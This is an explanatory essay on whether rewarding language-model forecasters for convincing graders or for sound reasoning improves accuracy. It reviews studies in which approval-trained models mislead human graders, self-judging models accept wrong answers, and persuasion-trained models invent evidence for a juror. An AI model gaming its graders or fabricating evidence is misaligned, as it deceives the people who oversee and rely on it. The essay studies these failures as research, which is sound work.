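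## What happens when a model is rewarded for convincing its graders?

The model becomes more convincing, but its forecasts improve only if better forecasting is one of the easier ways to earn a higher grade. In the most similar experiments, which trained models to answer questions, write programs and argue court cases, doing the task better was often not one of the easier ways.

### How training on grades works

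When a model is trained on grades, it writes several rationales for the same question, and a grader scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the high-scoring rationales more likely and text like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with a new batch. People are too slow to grade every batch, so developers usually collect some human grades and train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate them.

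One common method compares each grade with the average of its batch. Suppose a model answers the question about the central bank four times (all the numbers are invented):

| Forecast | Rationale | Grade (1–5) | Grade minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 words on falling inflation | 2.8 | −0.7 |
| 70% | The same point, plus how each committee member voted last time | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| 55% | 60 words that give both sides | 3.0 | −0.5 |
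| 85% | 130 words, including a made-up statistic | 4.3 | +0.8 |

Training makes the rationales with positive numbers more likely. Two of the four come with the same 70% forecast, so preferring the longer one doesn't improve accuracy. If the true chance of a cut is 70%, the forecasts of 55% and 85% are equally poor, with an expected Brier score of 0.23 against 0.21 for the best answer. Yet training discourages the 55% and encourages the 85% purely because of the accompanying text, since the calculation doesn't include what the bank actually does.

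The grade also doesn't show which of the 130 words earned it. Training makes all of them more likely, along with the 85% forecast, and relies on many repetitions to separate what helps from what doesn't. The model learns whatever raises the grade on average. That may be a real improvement, such as looking for similar past cases, if graders reward it and the forecast depends on what the model finds. It may also be length, a confident tone or a statistic that nobody checks.

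Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

training objective = average grade − β × distance from the original model

A larger penalty coefficient β keeps the model closer to its original way of writing, even when moving further away would earn a better grade. The penalty slows good changes as well as bad ones.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models that raise their scores without doing the intended task better. In the studies it reviews, real quality tends to improve early in training, then level off, and eventually fall while the score keeps rising. A little training on grades may therefore help. Collecting fresh human grades and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

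### Persuading Bob or helping him decide

Paul Christiano raised this worry before these experiments, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He listed pairs of goals in which one is easy to measure and the other is what people really want. One pair was persuading him of something and helping him find out what is true.

In Christiano's main example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for has to understand the question itself, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal, since it can try far more approaches than a human campaigner. He also thought people would cope for a while by noticing failures and improving their measures.

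The essay offers an argument but no data, and the argument applies less to forecasts that resolve soon. A model can learn to forecast June's rate decision by trial and error, because its Brier score can serve as the reward once the decision is announced. When it forecasts the chance that colds will halve by 2040, the grade on its rationale is one of the few quick signals available.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

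A developer can also use grades without any training, by having the model write sixteen rationales and keeping the one with the highest grade. Researchers often study this as a simple stand-in for training because its effect is easier to calculate. If grades follow a bell curve, the best of sixteen is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If grades and accuracy are jointly normal (the two-variable version of the bell curve) with correlation r, then

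expected gain in accuracy = 1.77 × r

The gain in accuracy is 0.12 standard deviations for the human ratings of ACE tips, where r was .07, and 0.41 for the marker score, where r was .23. The chosen rationale would come with a more accurate forecast than a randomly chosen one about 53% of the time using the human ratings and about 61% using the markers. Writing more rationales adds little. The best of a thousand is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which would raise the gain from human ratings only to 0.23. The gains from both methods are small partly because luck affects how accurate a single forecast turns out to be.

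The same formula applies to anything else that correlates with the grade. Length correlated with the human ratings at .62, so the highest-rated of sixteen rationales would be about 1.1 standard deviations longer than average. Choosing by these ratings therefore increases length about nine times as much as accuracy. Similarly, whatever criteria the ACE organisers used to choose tips, the tips were much longer than the rationales in the main sample, but Karvetski and colleagues found almost no difference in the accuracy of the forecasts.

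Even the small gains in accuracy may be overestimates for a model rewarded by graders, because the correlations come from people who weren't trying to maximise their grades. A tournament forecaster who cites five statistics has usually looked them up, and the forecast may be better because of that research. A model can make up the statistics, which may raise its grade just as much without improving the forecast.

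The ACE correlations also compare different people on many questions, whereas the sixteen candidates come from one model answering one question. If all sixteen give a probability of 70%, choosing among them can't change the accuracy.

Repeated training can raise grades further than choosing once among finished rationales. If five rounds each raised the average grade by 1.77 of the original standard deviations, the model would end up almost nine standard deviations above its starting point, writing rationales unlike any that the ACE raters saw. Nobody can tell from the ACE data how accurate its forecasts would then be. The simple arithmetic could also be too pessimistic, because training, unlike choosing among finished rationales, can change how a model thinks about every question.

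In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write sixteen computer programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them without seeing the tests that show which ones work. The model approved of its choice about 47% of the time when it had only one program to choose from, and about 88% of the time when it had sixteen. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

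When this judge assessed single programs, it accepted 45% of the wrong ones, and Zhou's other figures imply that it accepted nearly 90% of the correct ones. Yet using its verdicts to choose among sixteen programs for the same problem gained almost nothing. The judge may have been better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling good programs from bad ones for the same problem. On some problems, there may also have been no working program to choose. Either way, a grader that looks useful across many questions can be nearly useless for choosing among one model's answers to a single question.

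### Human graders with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human grades or on a reward model that imitates them. The study's two models had about 7 billion parameters each and are very weak by current standards.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences. In the programming task, they rewarded the model if its program passed the problem's two easiest tests, a rule meant to imitate how people check programs.

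People then judged answers that the models gave before and after training. For the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

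| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The figures for wrong answers, or false positive rates, cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it could answer. With the task-specific reward model, people's verdicts were wrong 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% after, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

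The graders don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself, the models were right more often and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the student graders had to rely more on their own simple tests. In one example, its wrong program passed every test the graders wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but programs like it often failed the first test a grader tried.

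### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the original paper's code. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They therefore could not check the argument against the passage and had little to reward except how good it sounded.

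The model in training saw only the first 482 of the passage's roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o judged that this was too little to determine the answer to 86–89% of the questions, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

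They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because the older model couldn't process texts that long, and had the model reason before it answered. They also gave the reward model new instructions. Training now raised correctness from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

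The missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model did little better than chance, but its correctness didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern must therefore have depended partly on the choice of model or on the prompts. Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking narrowly, as the reward rising while correctness falls. This definition excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its correctness stays the same, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues reported in people's verdicts.

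Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human graders, and nobody else appears to have done so since. Their corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and it is not known whether those answers became more convincing. They also didn't rerun the task-specific version, even though its reward model lacked the passage too. In the programming task, they found that training cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if errors like this explained most of the effect there.

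Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long passage, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage simulates realistic supervision. They said that shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that they had never instructed a model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could debate what counts as unintended.

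This defence is only partly convincing. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never mentions these choices. The experiment also took its reward data from earlier research in which the judges did not have the passage but had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations.

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they object to treating Wen and colleagues' figures as typical of ordinary training, where developers would normally make sure that the model and the grader had enough information.

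Developers can't fully do that with forecasts, because before the event neither the grader nor the forecaster has the information that settles the answer. The flawed reading experiment may therefore be more like forecast grading than the corrected one is. The two are still only loosely alike, because a grader can read the same news as the forecaster and check the facts in a rationale, while the reward models had nothing to check against.

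### Judges without an answer key

Later experiments used language models as graders. In Zhou's main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and the ones it had rejected less likely. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%. It accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%.

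When Zhou used the same method but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, caused the inflation.

The wrong answers also persuaded judges that had taken no part in the training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 92% after. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% before and 55% after. Adding judges doesn't correct a weakness that all of them share, just as adding raters didn't in the ACE tournament.

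The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so length does not explain the result. These answers were tidy but contained arithmetic errors. Correcting the judge for any preference for long answers would not have prevented this problem.

The effect was much smaller when the model was usually right. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the model's accuracy by only about 9 percentage points. A judge can't overrate a model by more than the share of answers the model gets wrong. Even when there is room for overrating, training doesn't always increase it. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, acceptance rose clearly in only three of five runs.

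Zhou found that, on maths problems, the judge accepted only 1% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. It accepted 72% when it was asked to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one first. This method requires a judge that can solve the problems, and this one solved 93% of them on its own. A grader of forecasts could write down its own probability first, but it doesn't know the outcome. If it then rewarded agreement, the forecaster would learn to copy the grader, including the grader's mistakes.

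### Made-up evidence

Wang and colleagues attribute fabricated reasoning to graders that reward plausible reasons without checking them. Such a grader sees the text but not the computation that produced the answer, so it gives real reasoning and a good imitation the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier or more reliable to produce. The model also has no incentive to report its reasoning faithfully. If it worked backwards as Farid did, it would get the same grade as a model that had started from the history.

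In the reading experiment, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Its early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but Wen and colleagues found that they were more convincing after training. One argument cited made-up economic figures, and the person judging it agreed with the wrong answer because of the "statement and statistics".

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, counted models' fabrications using criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence to check claims against. Small Qwen3 models acted as prosecutors and tried to convince a juror, played by a larger language model, that the defendant was guilty. After each of three messages, the juror gave its probability of conviction. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small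 bonus for following the required format.

The training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. At first, the smaller model raised a sceptical juror's probability of guilt from 10% to 59% on average. After a hundred training steps, it raised it to 96%. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of a man accused of murder during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

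When Wei and colleagues compared arguments on the same cases, the methods associated with the largest shifts in belief included misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror, but also some appeals to logic. The reward didn't distinguish honest methods from the others. Fabrication seemed to increase when the juror was sceptical. After training, the model invented evidence in 73% of trials when the juror started out neutral, and in nearly all of them when the juror started out sceptical.

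These results may not hold for human jurors. Some of the pressure consisted of lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which may work better on a language model that has to report a number than on a person. The same language model played the juror and checked the arguments for fabrications, so the counts depend on how it read the evidence.

The models sometimes failed to recognise their own invented claims as false. Wei and colleagues showed them these claims and asked whether they were true. The models got worse at spotting the inventions as training went on, even though the inventions became easier to spot. They also made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the trial than when it came on its own. Like the people who sincerely defended a photograph they hadn't chosen, a model can give false reasons without any sign that it has identified them as false.

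The best remedy Wei and colleagues found was to combine instructions on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest methods. Improving the models' ability to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. A similar penalty could work for made-up facts in a forecasting rationale, since a grader can check the rationale against the articles the model received. It would be harder to penalise a rationale whose facts are all true but played no part in the forecast.

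### The missing test on forecasts

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes rewarding models for their reasoning as well as for accurate forecasts. Experts would compare pairs of rationales, and a reward model would learn from their preferences. The paper presents this as an idea that needs further research.

Adding an outcome reward can make training favour a more accurate forecast, but it can't discourage made-up evidence in the rationale. In the example of the four invented rationales for the rate cut, the model could lose reward equal to its Brier score and gain a bonus for each grade point. The 85% forecast with the made-up statistic is graded 0.4 points higher than the longer rationale for 70%, but its expected Brier score is 0.0225 worse. If the bonus is more than about 0.056 per grade point, training still favours the 85% forecast.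 With a smaller bonus, training favours the 70% forecast, but the model can then move the made-up statistic into the rationale for 70%. Doing so wouldn't change the outcome reward, which depends only on the forecast probability and the outcome.

No published experiment seems to have trained a forecaster to write rationales that people or models find convincing and then measured its accuracy separately. The closest experiment used a rubric for sound reasoning, and its forecasts improved.

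If a model has largely settled on its forecast before it starts writing, as the larger Eternis model often had, training for persuasiveness might transform the rationale but leave the forecast more or less unchanged. Even then, the grades would become a less reliable guide to accuracy for readers. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 31 percentage points before training and by 6 points afterward.

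Researchers could test this with three copies of one forecasting model. They would train one on grades from readers who don't know the outcomes, train another on Brier scores, and leave the third untrained. All three would then forecast several hundred events that happen after the training ends, and new readers would grade the rationales. If the copy trained on grades got higher grades than the untrained copy but similar Brier scores, the training would have made its rationales more convincing without making its forecasts more accurate.

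## Does rewarding sound reasoning make forecasts more accurate?

Rewarding sound reasoning can make forecasts more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. In a forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their reasoning were less accurate than people held accountable for their results. A language model trained with a rubric for sound reasoning forecast better after training. The improvement was clear on one test but may have been due to chance on another.

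Rewarding sound reasoning means rewarding particular habits, such as checking sources or considering the opposing case, rather than how convincing a rationale is. But someone still has to judge from the text whether a forecaster has those habits.

### People who answered for their process

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups during the ten-month final ACE season. One group was accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts (outcome accountability), another for how they reached them (process accountability), a third for both (hybrid accountability), and a control group for neither.

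The organisers explained the scoring to process forecasters in a letter, which is included in the study's *Appendix*. One part of the score combined behaviours that had predicted accuracy. For the other part, trained raters judged how useful each forecaster's self-selected best comments were and how well they applied the project's training checklist. The top scorers would become "Super Process Analysts", a title modelled on "superforecaster".

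Taken together, the accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Among them, the outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and the gap grew over the season. After adjusting for teamwork and checklist use, the disadvantage of process accountability (0.098 on a rescaled Brier score) was about as large as the advantage of being in a team (0.095). The hybrid group trailed the outcome group by 0.037, which could be due to chance.

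The process group was better at sharing knowledge. Other forecasters rated 9,812 comments about eleven times each, without knowing the writer's group or accuracy. The process group's comments were rated 0.17 points higher than the outcome group's, and the hybrid group's were rated 0.14 points higher. Readers could name a comment as the reason they had changed their forecast, which let the researchers check whether the change improved accuracy. Process accountability did make readers more accurate, even though the writers' own forecasts were less accurate.

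Process forecasters got higher ratings mostly because they wrote longer comments and reported using more of the checklist. When the researchers controlled for both, the process group's lead in ratings fell from 0.17 to 0.01.

More accurate forecasters tended to write comments that others found more useful (r = .27), and in every group, people who reported using more of the checklist were more accurate. These correlations don't establish that process accountability produces the best forecasts, because forecasters can raise their process scores by polishing their comments without improving their forecasts.

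Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first and hurt later, because people who must defend their methods tend to stick to approved ones instead of experimenting. The growing gap fits their prediction of later harm.

The experiment tested one rather slow version of process accountability. The organisers had never used the comment ratings before, and they warned process forecasters that they might not see the ratings until the season ended. Until then, forecasters received monthly figures on their behaviour and a selection of other people's best comments. The organisers also wrote at the start of the letter that these forecasters would be judged on accuracy, which may be a copying error but would have confused anyone who received it. Faster and clearer feedback on reasoning might have worked better.

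It might also have made no difference. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, reports a series of studies in which accountability generally didn't improve judgment on tasks that involved a lot of luck, and sometimes made it worse.

Organisers can also teach sound reasoning without rewarding it. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 forecasters randomly assigned to training in probability with 199 who were not. The trained forecasters' rationales contained more of the markers that correlate with accuracy, but their forecasts were not significantly more accurate.

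This could mean that the training improved only the prose, but the groups were too small to show it. With groups this size, a difference in accuracy would have to reach about 0.19 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the training raised the marker score by 0.3 standard deviations, and the whole forecaster-level correlation of .51 between markers and accuracy were causal, accuracy would improve by only about 0.15 standard deviations. The experiment would fail to detect an improvement of that size about two times in three. Barbara Mellers and colleagues had already reported in 2014 that such training made forecasts in the tournament more accurate.

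### A rubric that ignores the outcome

Rewarding a language model for sound reasoning has one practical advantage over rewarding it for results, which is that nobody has to wait for the results. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a version of Qwen, an openly available model, that researches questions on the web before forecasting. Their rubric is outcome-blind, and its name, SEIPH, comes from its five dimensions:

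| Dimension | What earns marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for information that could change the forecast, and stopping when more searching adds little |
| Evidence | Using reliable, current sources about the right event, and not counting repeated reports as independent |
| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions, and considering the main alternative |
| Probability | Choosing and changing the probability for reasons that the evidence supports |
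| History | Keeping notes that preserve conflicting evidence without distorting it |

The last dimension concerns a notebook that the model updates whenever it finishes a line of research. It writes down its current probabilities, the evidence, what it has searched for and what it still has to do. The software then deletes the web pages the model has read, and the model continues with only the question and the notebook. A second language model, GLM-5.2, separately scores each segment, which is the work between two notebook entries.

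Each dimension has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 marks, so a segment can earn up to 30. The reward is

reward = G × U − (1 − G)

where U is the share of the available marks that the segment earned. G is 1 unless the judge finds a critical violation, in which case it is 0 and the reward drops to −1. The critical violations are invented or untraceable facts, a notebook that distorts the evidence, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome, and probabilities that aren't valid.

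Suppose a segment earns 22 marks, for a reward of 0.73. A made-up statistic might add two marks and raise the reward to 0.80, but if the judge catches it, the reward is −1. Inventing the statistic raises the average reward only if the judge catches fewer than about 4% of such inventions.

The penalty depends on the judge detecting a fabrication when it first appears. Because the software deletes old web pages, Chai and colleagues instruct the judge not to treat a claim in an inherited notebook as false just because its source is gone. A fabrication that the judge initially misses can therefore stay in the notebook as an accepted fact.

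The judge was also told not to reward length, self-praise or the number of searches, and not to make a forecast of its own. After the training, the models' average output per question still rose from 41,400 tokens to between 47,100 and 51,500, mostly because of longer reasoning. The extra text may have been useful, or the judge may have favoured it despite the instruction.

The notebook may make the model's writing more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. If the model leaves unemployment out of its notes, it can't use the unemployment figures in the next segment unless it finds them again or learned them in training. So the later forecast depends partly on what the model wrote down. Within the last segment, though, the model could still choose a probability first and justify it afterwards.

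### How much the forecasts improved

Before the rubric training, Chai and colleagues taught the model to use the notebook by having it imitate 4,730 example segments. GLM-5.2 had removed examples from runs with fabricated facts or similar errors, so this stage also favoured sound reasoning to some extent. The rubric training then used 680 questions.

The researchers tried two training methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO uses an extra network to predict the reward and reinforces behaviour that does better than predicted. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, much like the batch-average comparison described earlier. The researchers also tried both methods on the original model without the notebook, giving one reward for the whole run. The table gives Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, and 126 from Polymarket-Sim, which the researchers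 drew from the prediction market Polymarket.

| Model | ForecastBench | Polymarket-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | .198 | .221 |
| Original model with notebook | not tested | .193 |
| After imitating examples | .192 | .162 |
| Then rubric training with PPO | .151 | .147 |
| Then rubric training with GRPO | .176 | .160 |
| Original model, rubric training with PPO, no notebook | .197 | .238 |
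| Original model, rubric training with GRPO, no notebook | .179 | .162 |

(The last two Polymarket-Sim scores follow from each model's reported gap to the market's score.)

PPO with the notebook improved the ForecastBench score by 0.041, a large gain. On Polymarket-Sim it improved the score by 0.015, after the notebook and the imitation stage had together improved it by 0.059. GRPO's gains were smaller, at 0.016 on ForecastBench and 0.002 on Polymarket-Sim.

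Some of these gains could be luck. If the difference between two models' Brier scores on one question has a standard deviation of about 0.2 (a guess), chance could easily produce an average difference of 0.026 on 229 questions or 0.035 on 126. Only PPO's gain on ForecastBench is clearly larger than that. Even there, the questions aren't fully independent. The models forecast them all at about the same time, so one warm week could settle several questions about temperature.

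Which training method did better also depended on the test. PPO did better than GRPO with the notebook but much worse without it. On a third test, FutureX, which scores answers instead of probabilities, PPO left the score at 81.1% on the easiest questions and changed it from 67.9% to 67.7% on the next level, while GRPO reached 82.9% and 73.5%. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

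On Polymarket-Sim, rubric training didn't help the model pick the right side. It favoured the eventual outcome on 77.8% of questions before training and 77.0% after, a difference of one question. The Brier score improved because the model assigned better probabilities. All 26 forecasts in which the PPO model was more than 90% confident were right, though a forecaster who is right only 89% of the time would do the same about one time in twenty. The improvement fits the rubric, whose criteria include an anchor such as a base rate and some remaining uncertainty, and the ACE data, where extreme confidence was among the best signs of a poor forecast.

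Some of the improvement may also come from the model's use of market prices, which would be less impressive. The rubric allows them as evidence if the model identifies them as such, so Farid could have earned good marks for copying the futures market if he had said so. In one example, the GRPO model first gave a 4% chance that someone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. It then found that a central character was half-leprechaun and that the market price was high, and raised its forecast to 95%. Someone did say the word in the episode.

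On the Polymarket-Sim questions, copying the market price at the deadline would have earned a Brier score of .134, better than any model's. If rubric training mainly taught the model to give market prices more weight, that habit is sensible but would not help on questions without a market. Those include many of the long-run questions for which an outcome-blind reward would be most valuable.

Chai and colleagues don't report whether GLM-5.2's marks agree with human experts' marks or predict forecast accuracy. They also didn't train the same model on outcomes for comparison. Their results show that a model improved while it was being rewarded according to a rubric, but not which of the fifteen criteria helped or whether rewarding accuracy would have helped more.

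### Do errors in reasoning matter?

In a separate sample of 150 runs, in which leading models forecast 30 Polymarket questions, Chai and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for errors such as overstated evidence or faulty logic. The models picked the right outcome about as often in runs with errors as in runs without, which weakens the case for the rubric.

The researchers blame noisy outcomes, because a model can reason badly and get lucky. They argue that training should therefore reward the reasoning directly. Noise could hide a difference in a sample of only 150 runs. If half the runs contained errors and about 70% of all runs were right, a gap of up to 15 percentage points could be due to chance. The true limit is probably higher, because the runs cover only 30 questions.

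But the result would look the same if these errors didn't affect accuracy. If they do make forecasts worse, a large enough sample of outcomes will show it. Correcting errors whose effect would never show up in any sample can't improve accuracy, although it may still make the rationales more honest or more useful to a reader.

The errors could also change the size of the probability without changing which side the model favours. If the central bank cuts its rate, forecasts of 60% and 95% for a cut both count as right. This seems quite likely, since rubric training improved the probabilities on Polymarket-Sim without improving the share of right answers. Comparing the Brier scores of runs with and without errors would be a better test.

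The case for a rubric is easiest to see in a single update. Suppose the model reads a report and raises its forecast of a rate cut from 50% to 70%, and suppose 70% is the true chance. The update improves the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, a gain of 0.04. A reward based on the outcome gives the update a credit of 0.16 if the bank cuts and a penalty of 0.24 if it doesn't:

0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04

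The reward is right on average, but for any one update it has a standard deviation of 0.18, more than four times the 0.04 gain it is supposed to measure. A perfect rubric would give a credit of 0.04 every time.

Chai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof assumes that the rubric's score for a segment equals the change in the expected final reward, which nobody has shown for SEIPH. They also show that an imperfect rubric can still be the better signal if its errors are small compared with the noise it removes.

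That comparison changes as outcomes accumulate. Over a thousand independent updates like this one, the noise in the average outcome reward shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.006. A rubric that always gives overconfident updates 0.02 too much credit will still be wrong by 0.02 after a thousand updates. A rubric therefore has its greatest advantage when outcomes are scarce, but its errors are also hard to find then.

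### Training on outcomes instead

When many outcomes are available, training on them can also change how a model reasons. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) had a model read recent news and forecast whether an index of supply disruption for a country or a product would jump in the following month. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For example, a 70% forecast of a rate cut would earn −0.36 if the bank cut rates and −1.20 if it didn't.

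On 452 questions from after the training period, the model's Brier score improved from .143 to .079. Much of that improvement required no clever reasoning, because such jumps are rare and the untrained model's probabilities were poor. Always answering with the average rate from the training period, about 15%, would have scored .095, which is three quarters of the improvement.

Another language model then checked the reasoning for six habits that the reward didn't depend on. The average response showed 2.76 of them before training and 5.17 after. The share of responses that cited a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the share that revised an earlier estimate rose from 33% to 100%. The share that linked particular evidence to the outcome rose only from 67% to 70%.

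If a model adopts better habits when it is rewarded only for accuracy, that is some evidence that the habits help. But Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their check detects whether a habit is present, not whether the reasoning is correct. In their main example, the index for waste products had risen by 0.28 in the last month, and the model had to forecast whether it would rise by more than 0.46 in the next. The trained model calculated a chance of about 35% by assuming that the recent rise would continue, then 16% without that assumption, and gave a final forecast of 30%. The response contains a calculation, a comparison and a revision, but the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the rise would continue. The untrained model had forecast 20%, and jumps like this occurred in only 10% of the test questions.

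The three researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which developed the model, and the six habits they chose match differences they describe between the two versions. A rubric written by someone outside the company might show a smaller change.

Rewarding outcomes also does not directly train a model to use the reasoning it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the answers. They measured how much the reasoning affected the answers with a version of the forced-answer test, in which they cut the reasoning off at each point and checked how much the model's preference for its original answer changed.

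For the 3-billion-parameter model studied most closely, the causal importance of the reasoning fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and was close to zero on 18 by the end. The reasoning also became less useful to readers on 17 tasks, as measured by whether a second model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when shown the question. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer immediately learned about as well as one trained to reason first.

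Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One is to train the model first on a small set of good worked examples. The other is to add a reward for reasoning that influences the answer and is clear enough for another model to follow. The added reward didn't reduce accuracy. It tests whether the model used its reasoning, whereas SEIPH's judge reads the reasoning and decides whether it looks sound.

These were puzzles with definite answers, so the figures may not apply to forecasting. However, a reward for accurate forecasts also does not depend on the written reasons.

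### Fitting the rubric to results

Developers can also fit a rubric to outcomes before using it as a reward. UniPat AI claims to do something like this with its forecasting system, Echo. According to BriefGlance's *AI Super-Forecaster* (2026), Echo generates questions about events that haven't happened yet, and a process called Automated Rubric Search scores the model's reasoning on dozens of dimensions. The news site ohsem.me reports that the criteria cover both agreement with outcomes and the structure of the reasoning. Chai and colleagues say Echo chooses separate rubrics for different subject areas.

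Machine Heart's *Echo* reports that the system beat leading language models and human traders on a leaderboard. This is a press account of a company's claims, and the result covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the search for rubrics contributed.

A program that searches for a rubric may pick one that correlates with accuracy only by chance. Writing a rubric from theory avoids this risk. Suppose the program tries a thousand rubrics on a hundred forecasts, and none has any real connection with accuracy. Their correlations with accuracy will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about .1, and the best will reach about .32 by luck. That is well above the .19 that Karvetski and colleagues found for single forecasts with their marker score. The best rubric would not predict accuracy on new questions, so the developers need to test it on questions that weren't used in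 the search.

Karvetski and colleagues combined the two approaches, taking their markers from theory and the weights from outcomes. They couldn't have worked out from theory alone how much each marker matters. SEIPH uses only theory and weights its fifteen criteria equally. A model can therefore raise its score as much by improving its searches as by improving its probabilities, even if one improves accuracy more than the other.

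Rubrics that experts write without fitting can still carry useful information. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) had four language models score 792 attempts at difficult biology analyses against such rubrics. The scores correlated at only .24 with whether the final answer was right, partly because just 6% of the attempts succeeded. A successful attempt outscored an unsuccessful one about 79% of the time. However, the experts had worked through each analysis and knew the right answer when they wrote the rubric, which nobody can do for a forecast.

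The four judges' scores correlated at .93 with one another, far more strongly than with the results. A developer who checked only whether the judges agreed would have thought the rubric much better than it was.

A fitted rubric may also depend on the kind of outcome used to fit it. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues compared 24 features of programming agents' work, such as insufficient testing, with two kinds of outcome. In standard tests, the main failures among these features lowered the chance of success by 15 to 21 percentage points. In real projects, where success meant people accepted or kept the code, the effects were weaker and less consistent. Models trained only on the standard tests did no better than chance at predicting success in the real projects.

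Developers can collect thousands of outcomes for forecasting questions that resolve within days, such as those about share prices and football matches, but weights fitted to those questions may not suit a question about war in the 2030s.

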